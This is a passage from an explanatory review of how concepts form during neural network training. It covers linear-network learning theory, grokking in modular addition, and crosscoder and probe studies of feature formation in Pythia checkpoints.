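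Barez and colleagues note that few comparisons of SAE designs have rigorously accounted for variation between seeds. They recommend that researchers report stability across seeds, confirm features by intervention, and present a dictionary as one of several valid approximate decompositions. When the concept is known in advance, they consider probes and other supervised methods more reliable than SAEs. They also describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE and forces the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular, which makes the decomposition unique. Because this method changes the network itself, it helps with future models but can't recover how concepts developed in a model trained the ordinary way.

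Researchers also differ in what they want from these tools. Some want a complete mechanistic understanding of networks, while others take a more pragmatic approach and look for interventions that make models safer. These are two of the six research orientations that Barez and colleagues describe. Their survey also covers methods that explain a network's internal states in natural language. These explanations don't show whether two checkpoints share a representation, so studies of training still need a crosscoder or some form of matching.

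## Why concepts appear one after another, and sometimes suddenly

Probes and crosscoders can show when a concept appears in a network, but explaining why it appears then requires a theory of how training changes the weights. No complete theory exists for large language models, but researchers have an exact one for some very simple networks, and they have reverse-engineered a few small trained networks almost completely. In both cases, the network seems to learn nothing for long periods and then improves rapidly.

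### An exact theory for linear networks

A *deep linear network* has several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. Multiplying the weight matrices together gives a single layer that computes the same thing, so the extra layers add no new abilities, but they do change how the network learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived plateaus and rapid transitions in the training of such networks. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) then applied the mathematics to concepts, using a network with two layers of weights that learns to list the properties of things.

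An example close to one that Saxe and colleagues use has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). We can write this as a table with a 1 wherever an item has a property and a 0 elsewhere. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into patterns called *modes*. Each mode links a contrast among the items to the properties that go with it, and its *singular value* $s$ measures its strength. The mode that all four items share has strength √7 (about 2.65), the contrast between animals and plants has strength √3 (about 1.73), and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have strength 1.

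The network learns each mode separately, along the curve

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the strength of the mode in the network's predictions after $t$ passes through the data. It rises from a small value $a_0$, set by the random starting weights, to $s$, the strength of the mode in the data. The constant $\tau$ sets the timescale and is smaller when the learning rate is larger, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

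The curve has a simple origin. For a single mode, the network behaves as if it had just two weights in a row, and $a$ is their product. The gradient for each weight is the remaining error, $s-a$, multiplied by the other weight. If the two weights are equal, this gives

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a)$$

While both weights are tiny, their gradients are tiny too, so learning is very slow. As the weights grow, each speeds up the other's growth, until the error approaches zero and the curve levels off.

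Take $\tau = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.01$, with a broad distinction of strength 4 and a finer one of strength 2. A mode reaches half its final strength at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

The broad distinction reaches half its final strength at about $t = 0.75$, when the finer one is at only 9%. The finer one reaches half strength at about $t = 1.32$, when the broad one is at 99%. In a network with a single layer of weights, both would reach half strength at about $t = 0.69$, so the order depends on depth as well as on the data.

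Smaller starting weights make learning look more sudden because they lengthen the wait before the climb but not the climb itself. If $a_0$ is 0.00001, the broad distinction doesn't reach half strength until $t = 1.61$, but its climb from 10% to 90% still takes 0.55, the same as with a larger $a_0$.

### From broad distinctions to fine ones

Each mode adds one coordinate to the network's hidden activations. For item $i$ and mode $\alpha$, that coordinate is $\sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\,v_i^\alpha$, where $v_i^\alpha$ is the item's place in the contrast (for example, positive for animals and negative for plants). Until the network learns the contrast between canary and salmon, it represents the two in almost the same way. Animals therefore separate from plants first, and the representation of animals splits into birds and fish later. Saxe and colleagues prove that this happens for data generated by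 a branching tree, in which properties pass from ancestor to descendant with occasional mutations. Broad branches of such a tree have larger singular values because they account for more of the variation in the data. An older simulation with a nonlinear network showed the same sequence.

The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. In the table of four items, the correct value for "a salmon can fly" is 0. The mode common to all items contributes +0.25 to this prediction, the animal–plant mode another +0.25, and the canary–salmon mode −0.5. Because the network learns the canary–salmon mode last, its predicted value rises above 0 before returning to it. A single-layer network never does this. If a probe finds a wrong association at an early checkpoint, the network may not yet have learned the mode that corrects it.

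The strength of a distinction determines when the network learns it, and broad distinctions needn't be the strongest. Saxe and colleagues construct data in which groups within the same broad category have opposite properties. In that data, the narrower categories have the larger singular values, so the network would learn them first.

Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose that $K_o$ of $N_o$ items belong to a category, and that $K_f$ of $N_f$ properties are typical of it. An item in the category has each typical property with probability $p$, while all other combinations of item and property occur with probability $q$. The *coherence* of the category is

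$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

and the network doesn't pick up the category if $C$ is 1 or less. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, the first fraction is 1. Among 1,000 items with 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, which is enough. One of 30 items and 30 properties has 0.71, and noise drowns it out.

These results assume linear units, small random starting weights, uncorrelated inputs, and a learning rate so low that the network sees many examples before its weights change much. Practical networks are nonlinear and their inputs are correlated. Saxe and colleagues also point out that a linear network can't make its response to one input depend on the context, which a language model does for nearly every word. The theory explains why concepts would appear in a particular order, but its formula can't be used to calculate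 when a concept will appear in a real model.

### How general the order is

Some of the theory carries over to nonlinear networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) traces plateaus to *saddle points*, where the gradient is zero but some small change to the weights would still lower the loss. Training slows down near these points. At the saddle points the paper describes, the network computes something that a smaller network could also compute. After each plateau, it uses one or a few more units, which are neurons in an ordinary layer and attention heads in an attention layer.

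Which unit or mode comes next depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the data determine the order through the singular values. In a simplified form of attention, the starting weights matter more, because growth there resembles the equation $dv/dt = v^2$, whose solution is $v(t) = 1/(1/v_0 - t)$. Suppose one head starts at $v_0 = 0.02$ and another at 0.01. At $t = 49$, the first has reached 1 while the second is still below 0.02, so a twofold difference has grown to about fiftyfold.

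Zhang and colleagues tested this difference in simulations. Making all the singular values equal removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in attention models. Adding heads to the attention model also shortened its plateaus, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more random draws. Widening the linear network had very little effect on its plateaus.

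Plateaus tend to disappear when the starting weights are large, and networks that use the tanh function instead of ReLU probably don't generally learn in these stages. The mathematics is incomplete for deep networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the best route away from very small starting weights favours a single direction in the deeper layers, which resembles the linear case. The proof covers only the first escape, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists the rest of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

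The order also depends on the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. An optimiser called Muon evens out the size of each update across its directions, which removes the advantage of strong modes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes theory in which an idealised version of Muon learns all modes of a linear network at the same time. In practice, though, networks train on small random batches, and *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the noise from these batches brings back one-at-a-time learning. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) finds the reverse order in a simple linear classifier, which amplifies weak features before strong ones when trained with an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss.

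Networks trained on real data show something like a progression from simple to complex. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a science of training dynamics, reviews experiments in which networks first learn the average differences between classes, then how pairs of input values vary together, and later more complicated statistics. It cautions that training may favour frequent patterns, which in natural data also happen to be simple. The linear theory doesn't separate the two explanations either, because more frequent patterns have larger singular values.

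### Grokking in modular addition

Some sudden gains come long after a network has fit its training data. Researchers at OpenAI reported the first clear case in January 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a small transformer had memorised its training examples but did badly on new ones. A team member left it training while on holiday, and when the team looked again, it was getting the new ones right. The team called this *grokking*, after a science-fiction novel's word for deep understanding.

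The usual test case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, so with 12 numbers, 11 + 2 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network quickly got all its training pairs right. Accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

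They worked out the algorithm that the network had learned. Its first layer places each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $wn$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It does this by storing $\cos(wn)$ and $\sin(wn)$. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to find the angle of the sum, using identities familiar from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

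For every possible answer $c$, the output weights then compute $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This has its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

One circle isn't enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because eight steps at that frequency go almost exactly once around the circle. At frequency 35, that wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

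The position of the sum on these circles passes the three tests for an internal concept. Nanda and colleagues could read it from directions in the MLP activations, and it covers every pair of numbers with the same sum. The network also uses it. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27 nats, higher than the 4.73 nats from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs considerably worsened its performance, while removing everything except these five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

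With the algorithm known, they could go back and look for it at earlier checkpoints. They used two *progress measures*:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the circular algorithm improves, even if something else in the network is spoiling the answers.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removal of the five frequencies. It stays low while the network answers from memory and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

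For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the algorithm was forming. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary loss on both training and test pairs hardly changed. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed most of the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly dropped. The memorised solution had presumably been adding noise to the answers for unseen pairs, which hid an algorithm that already worked fairly well.

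Researchers can calculate these measures only if they already know the finished algorithm. Barez and colleagues note that this is typical of progress measures, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when a network would grok. Networks also don't all learn the same algorithm. Quanta Magazine reports that a team at MIT could identify the algorithm in only about 40% of the networks it trained on modular arithmetic. Of those it could identify, some used the circular method above and others used a variant that the team compared to slicing a pizza.

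### What sets the delay

One explanation for the delay is that weight decay, which penalises large weights, affects the two solutions differently. Memorising takes larger weights for every additional example, while the general algorithm needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. Barez and colleagues report that this account correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data. In "semi-grokking", the two solutions need weights of about the same size, and the network generalises late and only partly.

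More weight decay should then shorten the wait, and up to a point it does. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), networks took 12,700 steps to grok with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2,100 steps with 1.0. At 0.01 or less, none of them generalised within the experiment. At 2.0 only three of ten did, and at 5.0 none did, because the decay kept the weights too small.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, studied the *weight norm*, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. It rises during memorisation and then falls under weight decay. For a given task and weight decay, their networks grokked at almost the same norm every time, varying by only 1–2% when the amount of training data changed. But the networks didn't need to reach that norm to grok. When the researchers rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at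 values between 0.85 and 1.15 times the usual one, the networks grokked at every value tried. The time to grok grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each additional 10%. Rescaling the weights only once made little difference, since training soon brought the norm back.

The norm therefore affects the speed of the transition but is not a condition for it. This law may have little relevance to language models. Truong and colleagues found that it changes in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, so the overall size of the weights matters less. Most transformers use some normalisation of this type.

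Researchers also disagree about whether weight decay is necessary. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without weight decay or some other penalty on complexity. But Truong and colleagues cite studies in which networks grokked without weight decay, even as their weights grew, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the delay persists without it. Experiments on modular addition also differ in when the test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues saw it drop while the weights were shrinking. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most of the drop came while the weights were still growing and weight decay was removing unneeded frequencies. That study used a different architecture and trained on 75% of the pairs instead of 30%.

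*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes how weight decay alone can produce a delay. Some changes to the weights don't affect the network's answers on the training data. The gradient doesn't act on these, so only weight decay can correct them, and it is slow. Suppose a model has two weights, $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the correct answer is always $x_1$. The only training example has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, while the test example has both equal to 1. The weights start at $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2$, the learning rate is 0.1, and the weight decay is 0.01. The loss is half the squared error, and an answer counts as right if it is within 0.1 of the correct one. The model gets the training example right after 23 steps. Because $x_2 = 0$ in training, only weight decay changes $w_2$, shrinking it by 0.1% per step, so the model gets the test example right only after about 2,900 steps.

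This model has grokked without forming any new representation. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) shows that delays proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay) occur both in networks that learn new features and in models whose features never change. Delayed generalisation alone is therefore not evidence that a network has formed a concept. For modular addition, the evidence that one has formed comes from the ablations and the progress measures.

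### Selection or construction

A separate question is whether the random starting weights already contain a new concept's structure in a weak form, which training mostly selects and amplifies, or whether training builds that structure.

If training selects among candidate features already present in the starting weights, measurements of those weights should predict which features a unit will end up with. Different random seeds should produce different features from the same data, and wider networks should do better because they contain more candidates. If training builds new features instead, the starting weights should be poor predictors, and the features a network learns should depend on the data rather than the seed.

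Much of the support for selection comes from work on pruning, the removal of weights from a network. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) reported small subnetworks, often less than 10–20% of the size of the original, that learn as well as the full network when reset to their starting weights and trained alone. The same subnetworks learn less well from other starting weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network* (2020) found that large random networks contain subnetworks that perform as well as a trained network without any change to their weights.

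This is weaker evidence for selection than it seems, because finding the subnetwork is itself a search for good performance over a huge number of options. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to keep 500 of 1,000 weights, so the network contains the subnetwork in much the same sense that a block of marble contains a statue. The original lottery tickets also still need training, so their starting weights make a solution easy to reach but don't contain it.

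He and colleagues answer this more precisely for modular addition. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Any list of 23 numbers is a sum of waves, so each neuron's random starting weights contain all 11 possible frequencies, plus a constant. By the end of training, nearly all the weight in each neuron is in one frequency. When the weights start small, the frequencies in a neuron grow independently, and the one that comes to dominate has the best combination of starting size and alignment between the neuron's input and output weights. They prove this for a simplified version of the network, and the result matches what selection predicts.

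But the starting weights contain these frequencies only because every list of numbers does. Training creates the alignment by shifting the waves in each neuron until the phase of the output weights is twice the phase of the input weights, as the trigonometric identity requires. A single neuron still gives a noisy answer, and the network gets the sum right because many neurons with different phases cancel one another's errors. The selection picture therefore fits the choice of frequency in each neuron well, but it doesn't explain the algorithm.

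In the linear theory, the data determine the modes, and the random seed affects only which neurons represent them. Saxe and colleagues show that two networks trained from different small random weights can have almost exactly the same similarities between items, even though their individual neurons respond quite differently. With large starting weights, the similarities differ too. Claims about selection therefore need to specify whether they are about what a network represents or which neurons represent it.

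### Jumps that come from the metric

Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer and counts it as right only if every token is correct. If errors are independent, a model's score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60% as its accuracy per token goes from 50% to 80% to 95%. The score would stay near zero for a long time and then jump. Truong and colleagues cite an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that metrics like this account for part of the abrupt "emergent" abilities reported in larger models. Nanda and colleagues also note that as language models get larger, their scores jump on many benchmarks while their loss declines smoothly.

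A continuous measure, such as loss, can show whether the jump comes from the scoring. In the two-weight model, it does. Test accuracy goes from 0 to 100% in a single step, but test error, after an early rise, had been shrinking steadily since about step 40, and a stricter or looser tolerance would move the jump. The plateaus of deep linear networks don't come from the scoring, because they appear in the squared error itself, and smaller starting weights can make the transition arbitrarily short relative to the plateau before it.

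The sudden improvement in grokking on modular addition is also real, because the test loss itself stays high for thousands of passes through the training data before it drops. The restricted loss shows that the algorithm behind the improvement grew much more gradually, though not at a perfectly steady rate. Restricted loss fell faster once grokking began, and the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies mostly during the final cleanup. So the network improved its predictions and removed the memorised solution suddenly, but formed the circular representation more gradually.

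The choice of measure matters in the same way for concepts inside a language model. A probe's accuracy can jump when the model's activations cross the probe's decision boundary, and shrinkage can have the same effect in an L1 crosscoder. A probe's probabilities, or the change in loss after an ablation, better show whether the concept itself formed abruptly.

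## When concepts form in language models

No exact theory predicts when a concept will appear in a language model, so researchers look for it in checkpoints saved during training. Most use the Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps on about two million tokens per step. Step 1,000 therefore comes after about two billion tokens, or 0.7% of training. Checkpoints were saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every thousand steps from step 1,000, so a concept that formed at step 600 would first show up at step 1,000.

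### Word frequencies before features

According to Ge and colleagues, Pythia models first learn how common each token is (*unigram* statistics) and which tokens tend to follow which (*bigram* statistics). A model using only unigram statistics can't reduce its loss below a certain floor, and bigram statistics lower that floor. In a text that alternates between A and B, for example, a model using only unigram statistics gives each token a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. A model using bigram statistics can predict every token after the first, so its loss is close to zero.

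Ge and colleagues measured how much the predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B differed from the true unigram and bigram statistics. Both gaps closed early in training, when the loss was approaching the lowest value achievable with these statistics alone and few new features had formed. They therefore divide pretraining into a *statistical learning phase* and a later *feature learning phase*, when the model lowers its loss further by forming sparse features in superposition.

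They also estimated how much of the activation space the features occupy. The share of a dimension that feature $i$ has to itself at a given checkpoint is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (u_i\cdot v_j)^2}$$

Here $v_i$ stands for the crosscoder's decoder vector for feature $i$, and $u_i$ for that vector scaled to length 1. Three features at 120 degrees in a plane each have $D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, which adds up to the plane's two dimensions. In both Pythia models, the total first fell and then rose around the transition, which would fit old features being squeezed together to make room for new ones. In Pythia-160M it reached about 70% of the available dimensions. That level partly reflects the size of the dictionary, so the fall and rise are better evidence than the 70%.

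The change in the models' predictions is more gradual than the two phases suggest. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to words with estimates based on sequences of one to five words, using 1,418 checkpoints. These included Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two architectures that are not transformers. The match with single-word frequencies peaked first, then the match with pairs, then with longer sequences. This pattern held for every model tested, but we can't tell from it how a model makes its predictions. A model that formed a real plural feature would probably also match the five-word statistics better than before.

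### Most features form near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues used crosscoders and found that features typically developed in one of two ways. Some existed in the random network before training, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and grew, either abruptly or gradually, to peak at various later points. Most features also turned sharply around step 1,000, to a direction nearly perpendicular to their old one, and rotated slowly after that.

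Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted this long was present in nearly all of them.

The result held for two more random seeds of Pythia-160M, for a crosscoder trained on different text, and for a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford. New features in the GPT-2 model also appeared around step 1,000, even though its batches hold only about half a million tokens and it had been trained on about a quarter as much text as Pythia by that step. This suggests that the number of weight updates matters more than the amount of text, though it is only one comparison.

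More complex features tended to peak later, but the link was modest. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen new features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between this rating and peak time was 0.309, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing. The ratings are also rough, because they are based on the ten texts that activated each feature most.

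### Different features behind the same skill

To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to ignore the singular noun "desk". Ge and colleagues traced the features that Pythia-160M uses for such sentences. Two features for plural nouns appeared first, one of them specialised in plural subjects. A feature for compound subjects and for phrases like "near the desk" appeared next. Two features that mark the end of such a phrase appeared last, one more accurate than the other.

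At different points in training, the phrase feature and each of the two end-of-phrase features contributed most to the model's performance. A plot of accuracy alone would not have shown these changes. The two end-of-phrase features may be separate concepts, or one concept whose triggers changed and which the crosscoder split into two latents, as it did with the feature for repeated text.

Bayazit and colleagues studied such changes in three open models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They calculated each checkpoint's share of a feature's indirect effect on the choice of verb form, and called these shares *Relative Indirect Effects* (RelIE). A feature that matters at only one checkpoint scores 1 there and 0 elsewhere. They estimated the indirect effects from gradients.

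They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the middle layer's activations changed a lot. Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion (about step 2,000). Here are some of the features they found in a crosscoder for three of its checkpoints, with their RelIE scores:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
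|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The letters "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

As training progressed, features for grammatical categories became more important than before, while those for particular word endings became less so. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 and 286 billion tokens. Many of the 100 features with the largest effects mattered at both checkpoints, but others mattered at only one. In OLMo-1B, more abstract features kept appearing until training ended at 3 trillion tokens.

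To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues ablated the top features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The relative damage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with RelIE, but 0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo with decoder norms, so RelIE is the better guide to when a feature matters for a task.

The score is less reliable as a guide to when a feature forms. Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so a feature with effects of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.11 scores 0, 0 and 1. It looks new at the last checkpoint, although its effect barely changed. A feature that exists but has no effect on this task can also score zero. And since they measured nothing between 4 and 286 billion tokens, the "man" feature could have regained its importance at any point in the last 98% of training.

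### Induction heads, a concept that needs another first

Some concepts can't form until the model has formed another. The best-studied case involves *induction heads*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked these through the training of transformers of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Each attention module contains several *heads*, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them into the current token's residual stream. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Marlow Finch" and "Marlow" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Finch".

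To do this, the head has to find the token that followed the first "Marlow". It compares the current token with what the residual stream contains at each earlier position. At "Finch", the stream at first holds information about "Finch" but not about the word before it, so "Marlow" has nothing to match. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token's stream. The stream at "Finch" then also holds "preceded by Marlow", which the induction head can match to copy "Finch" forward.

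The two heads in an induction circuit have to be in different layers, because all the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. One-layer models don't form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation with a "smeared key", which builds the previous token's contribution into the attention calculation itself. Barez and colleagues note that the circuit could then form within a single layer. They also point out that removing an induction head from a trained model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not how the head developed.

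An induction head can get the information it needs from more than one previous-token head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) identified three previous-token heads in the first layer of a small network. Each was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance accuracy.

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of steps before induction heads begin to form is about

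$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, this gives about 390 steps or 0.8 billion tokens. For the Stanford GPT-2 model, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 780 steps but only 0.4 billion tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

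Induction heads also depend on the training text. They never formed in models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short sequences rarely repeat a pair of words. When Aoyama and colleagues changed how many sequences contained repeated pairs, the heads became stronger or weaker but started to form at about the same time.

Other studies differ on when induction develops. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads appear around step 1,000 in seven Pythia models. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that features for the preceding token form between steps 1,000 and 5,000, as expected, but that most induction features form between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The two studies measured different things. Researchers usually identify an induction head by its attention on random tokens repeated once, while Ge and colleagues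 looked for features that activate when a pair of tokens begins to repeat but not when it first appears. A model could learn a general copying mechanism early and form features for particular kinds of repetition later, though neither study tested this.

Even similar attention heads in one model can form at different times. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found that two induction heads in a two-layer model developed several thousand training steps apart.

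*What Survives the Reset* (2026) shows how much induction heads contribute early in training by comparing a model that started from weights trained on English with one that started from scratch. The pretrained model formed induction heads first, and its advantage in perplexity, a measure based on loss, peaked at about 30% while only it had them. Most of that advantage disappeared once the other model formed its own, after 15 to 30 million words. Induction heads aren't the only source of a head start, since weights trained on an artificial language gave an advantage of about 15% before any of the models had induction heads.

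### A proposed backbone of 50 features

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features have life history. And we should care* that early in training, about 50 long-lived features form a "carrier scaffold" around which the rest of the model's representations develop.

Researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched latents between consecutive checkpoints if their activations correlated at 0.5 or higher. A latent counts as a *carrier* if its chain of matches is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. This gave 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger one were present.

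The definition partly explains this. The six checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, so a latent that appears after step 40,000 can't qualify. When Stecher and colleagues required a latent to be present at all six, 100% of the carriers were necessarily there at step 1,000.

To test whether the model depends on the carriers, they removed all of them at once and compared the damage with that from two control groups of about the same size. One group consisted of equally broad latents that didn't last. The other consisted of latents at the bottom of the hierarchy, with no narrower latents beneath them. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals:

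| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad latents that didn't last | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom-level latents | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for the carriers and the broad latents overlap considerably, which doesn't rule out a difference but leaves the effect of persistence uncertain. Stecher and colleagues emphasise that removing carriers harms the model about 91 times as much as removing bottom-level latents. That ratio means little, because the harm from removing bottom-level latents is indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model, where the measurements are more precise, the ratio is about 2. Removing the bottom-level latents there also does more harm than removing the broad ones, which is hard to reconcile with a hierarchy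 that depends on its broadest latents.

Unexpectedly, the damage also comes mostly from carriers without clear meanings. In Pythia-160M, removing the 32 carriers with reasonably clear meanings, such as words that open a sentence or express causation, raised the loss by 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19, many of which fire on encoding errors and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, raised it by 0.91 nats (interval 0.06 to 2.55). If this model has a backbone, there is little evidence that recognisable concepts are part of it.

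Another concern is how little data the dictionaries were trained on. Stecher and colleagues trained each one on 256,000 activations (4,000 steps with batches of 64), which in Pythia-160M is about five activations per latent. By comparison, Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 800 million tokens. Broad latents tend to reappear in separately trained dictionaries even when the network hasn't changed, so some carriers may have lasted because they are easy for an autoencoder to find again. Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random seeds and with longer-trained dictionaries. The number of carriers varied by at most 12% across seeds, and in the larger model, removing the carriers always did more harm than removing the broad latents. However, a stable number doesn't show that the same latents come back, and showing that would require a noise baseline.

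The evidence is stronger for an early burst of change than for a backbone. Stecher and colleagues also found that the tokens that carriers fire on were largely settled by step 1,000, while the carriers' directions kept changing for much longer. This roughly agrees with the slow rotation in the crosscoders.

### Knowing the answer before giving it

A model can represent a concept before its outputs show it. The last step in a language model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix, or *readout*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and is also learned during training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that Pythia's readout reorganises most between steps 512 and 1,600. By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B could identify almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice between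 verb forms was still at chance.

In small models, raising only the readout's learning rate made the readout develop sooner and closed the gap between probe and output earlier, but final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Researchers who date a concept by the model's answers may therefore be measuring when the readout developed. The same applies to RelIE, since it measures a feature's effect on those answers. A probe can instead give too early a date, because it can detect plurality before the model uses it. The two dates together give a range in which the concept came into use.

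### Why the studies agree on dates but not on features

The studies broadly agree that many changes happen near step 1,000 of Pythia's training. Most new features start to form, induction heads appear, the readout reorganises and accuracy on subject-verb agreement climbs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies share a model family, training data and a gap between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. Pythia's learning rate also stops rising at step 1,430, which might affect the timing of these changes. In one of the small models from *Learning to Read Out*, halving the learning-rate warm-up made no visible difference to when the readout developed, but nobody has repeated the test for features inside a large model.

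The studies' findings differ much more on how long features last. Most features in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders lasted for most of training. Stecher and colleagues found only 51 long-lived latents in Pythia-160M, compared with 2,408 latents active at the final checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues' results fall in between, with many features that matter at one checkpoint but not at another.

Their definitions explain much of this. A crosscoder's shared list of latents makes it easy for a feature to count as persistent. Matching separate dictionaries breaks a chain of matches whenever an autoencoder fails to learn a latent again. Under RelIE, a feature counts as gone if it stops affecting one task, even if the model still uses it for others. None of the three methods requires the same neurons to carry the feature throughout. Anyone claiming that a concept "persisted" therefore has to specify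 whether its triggers, its direction or its effect stayed the same.

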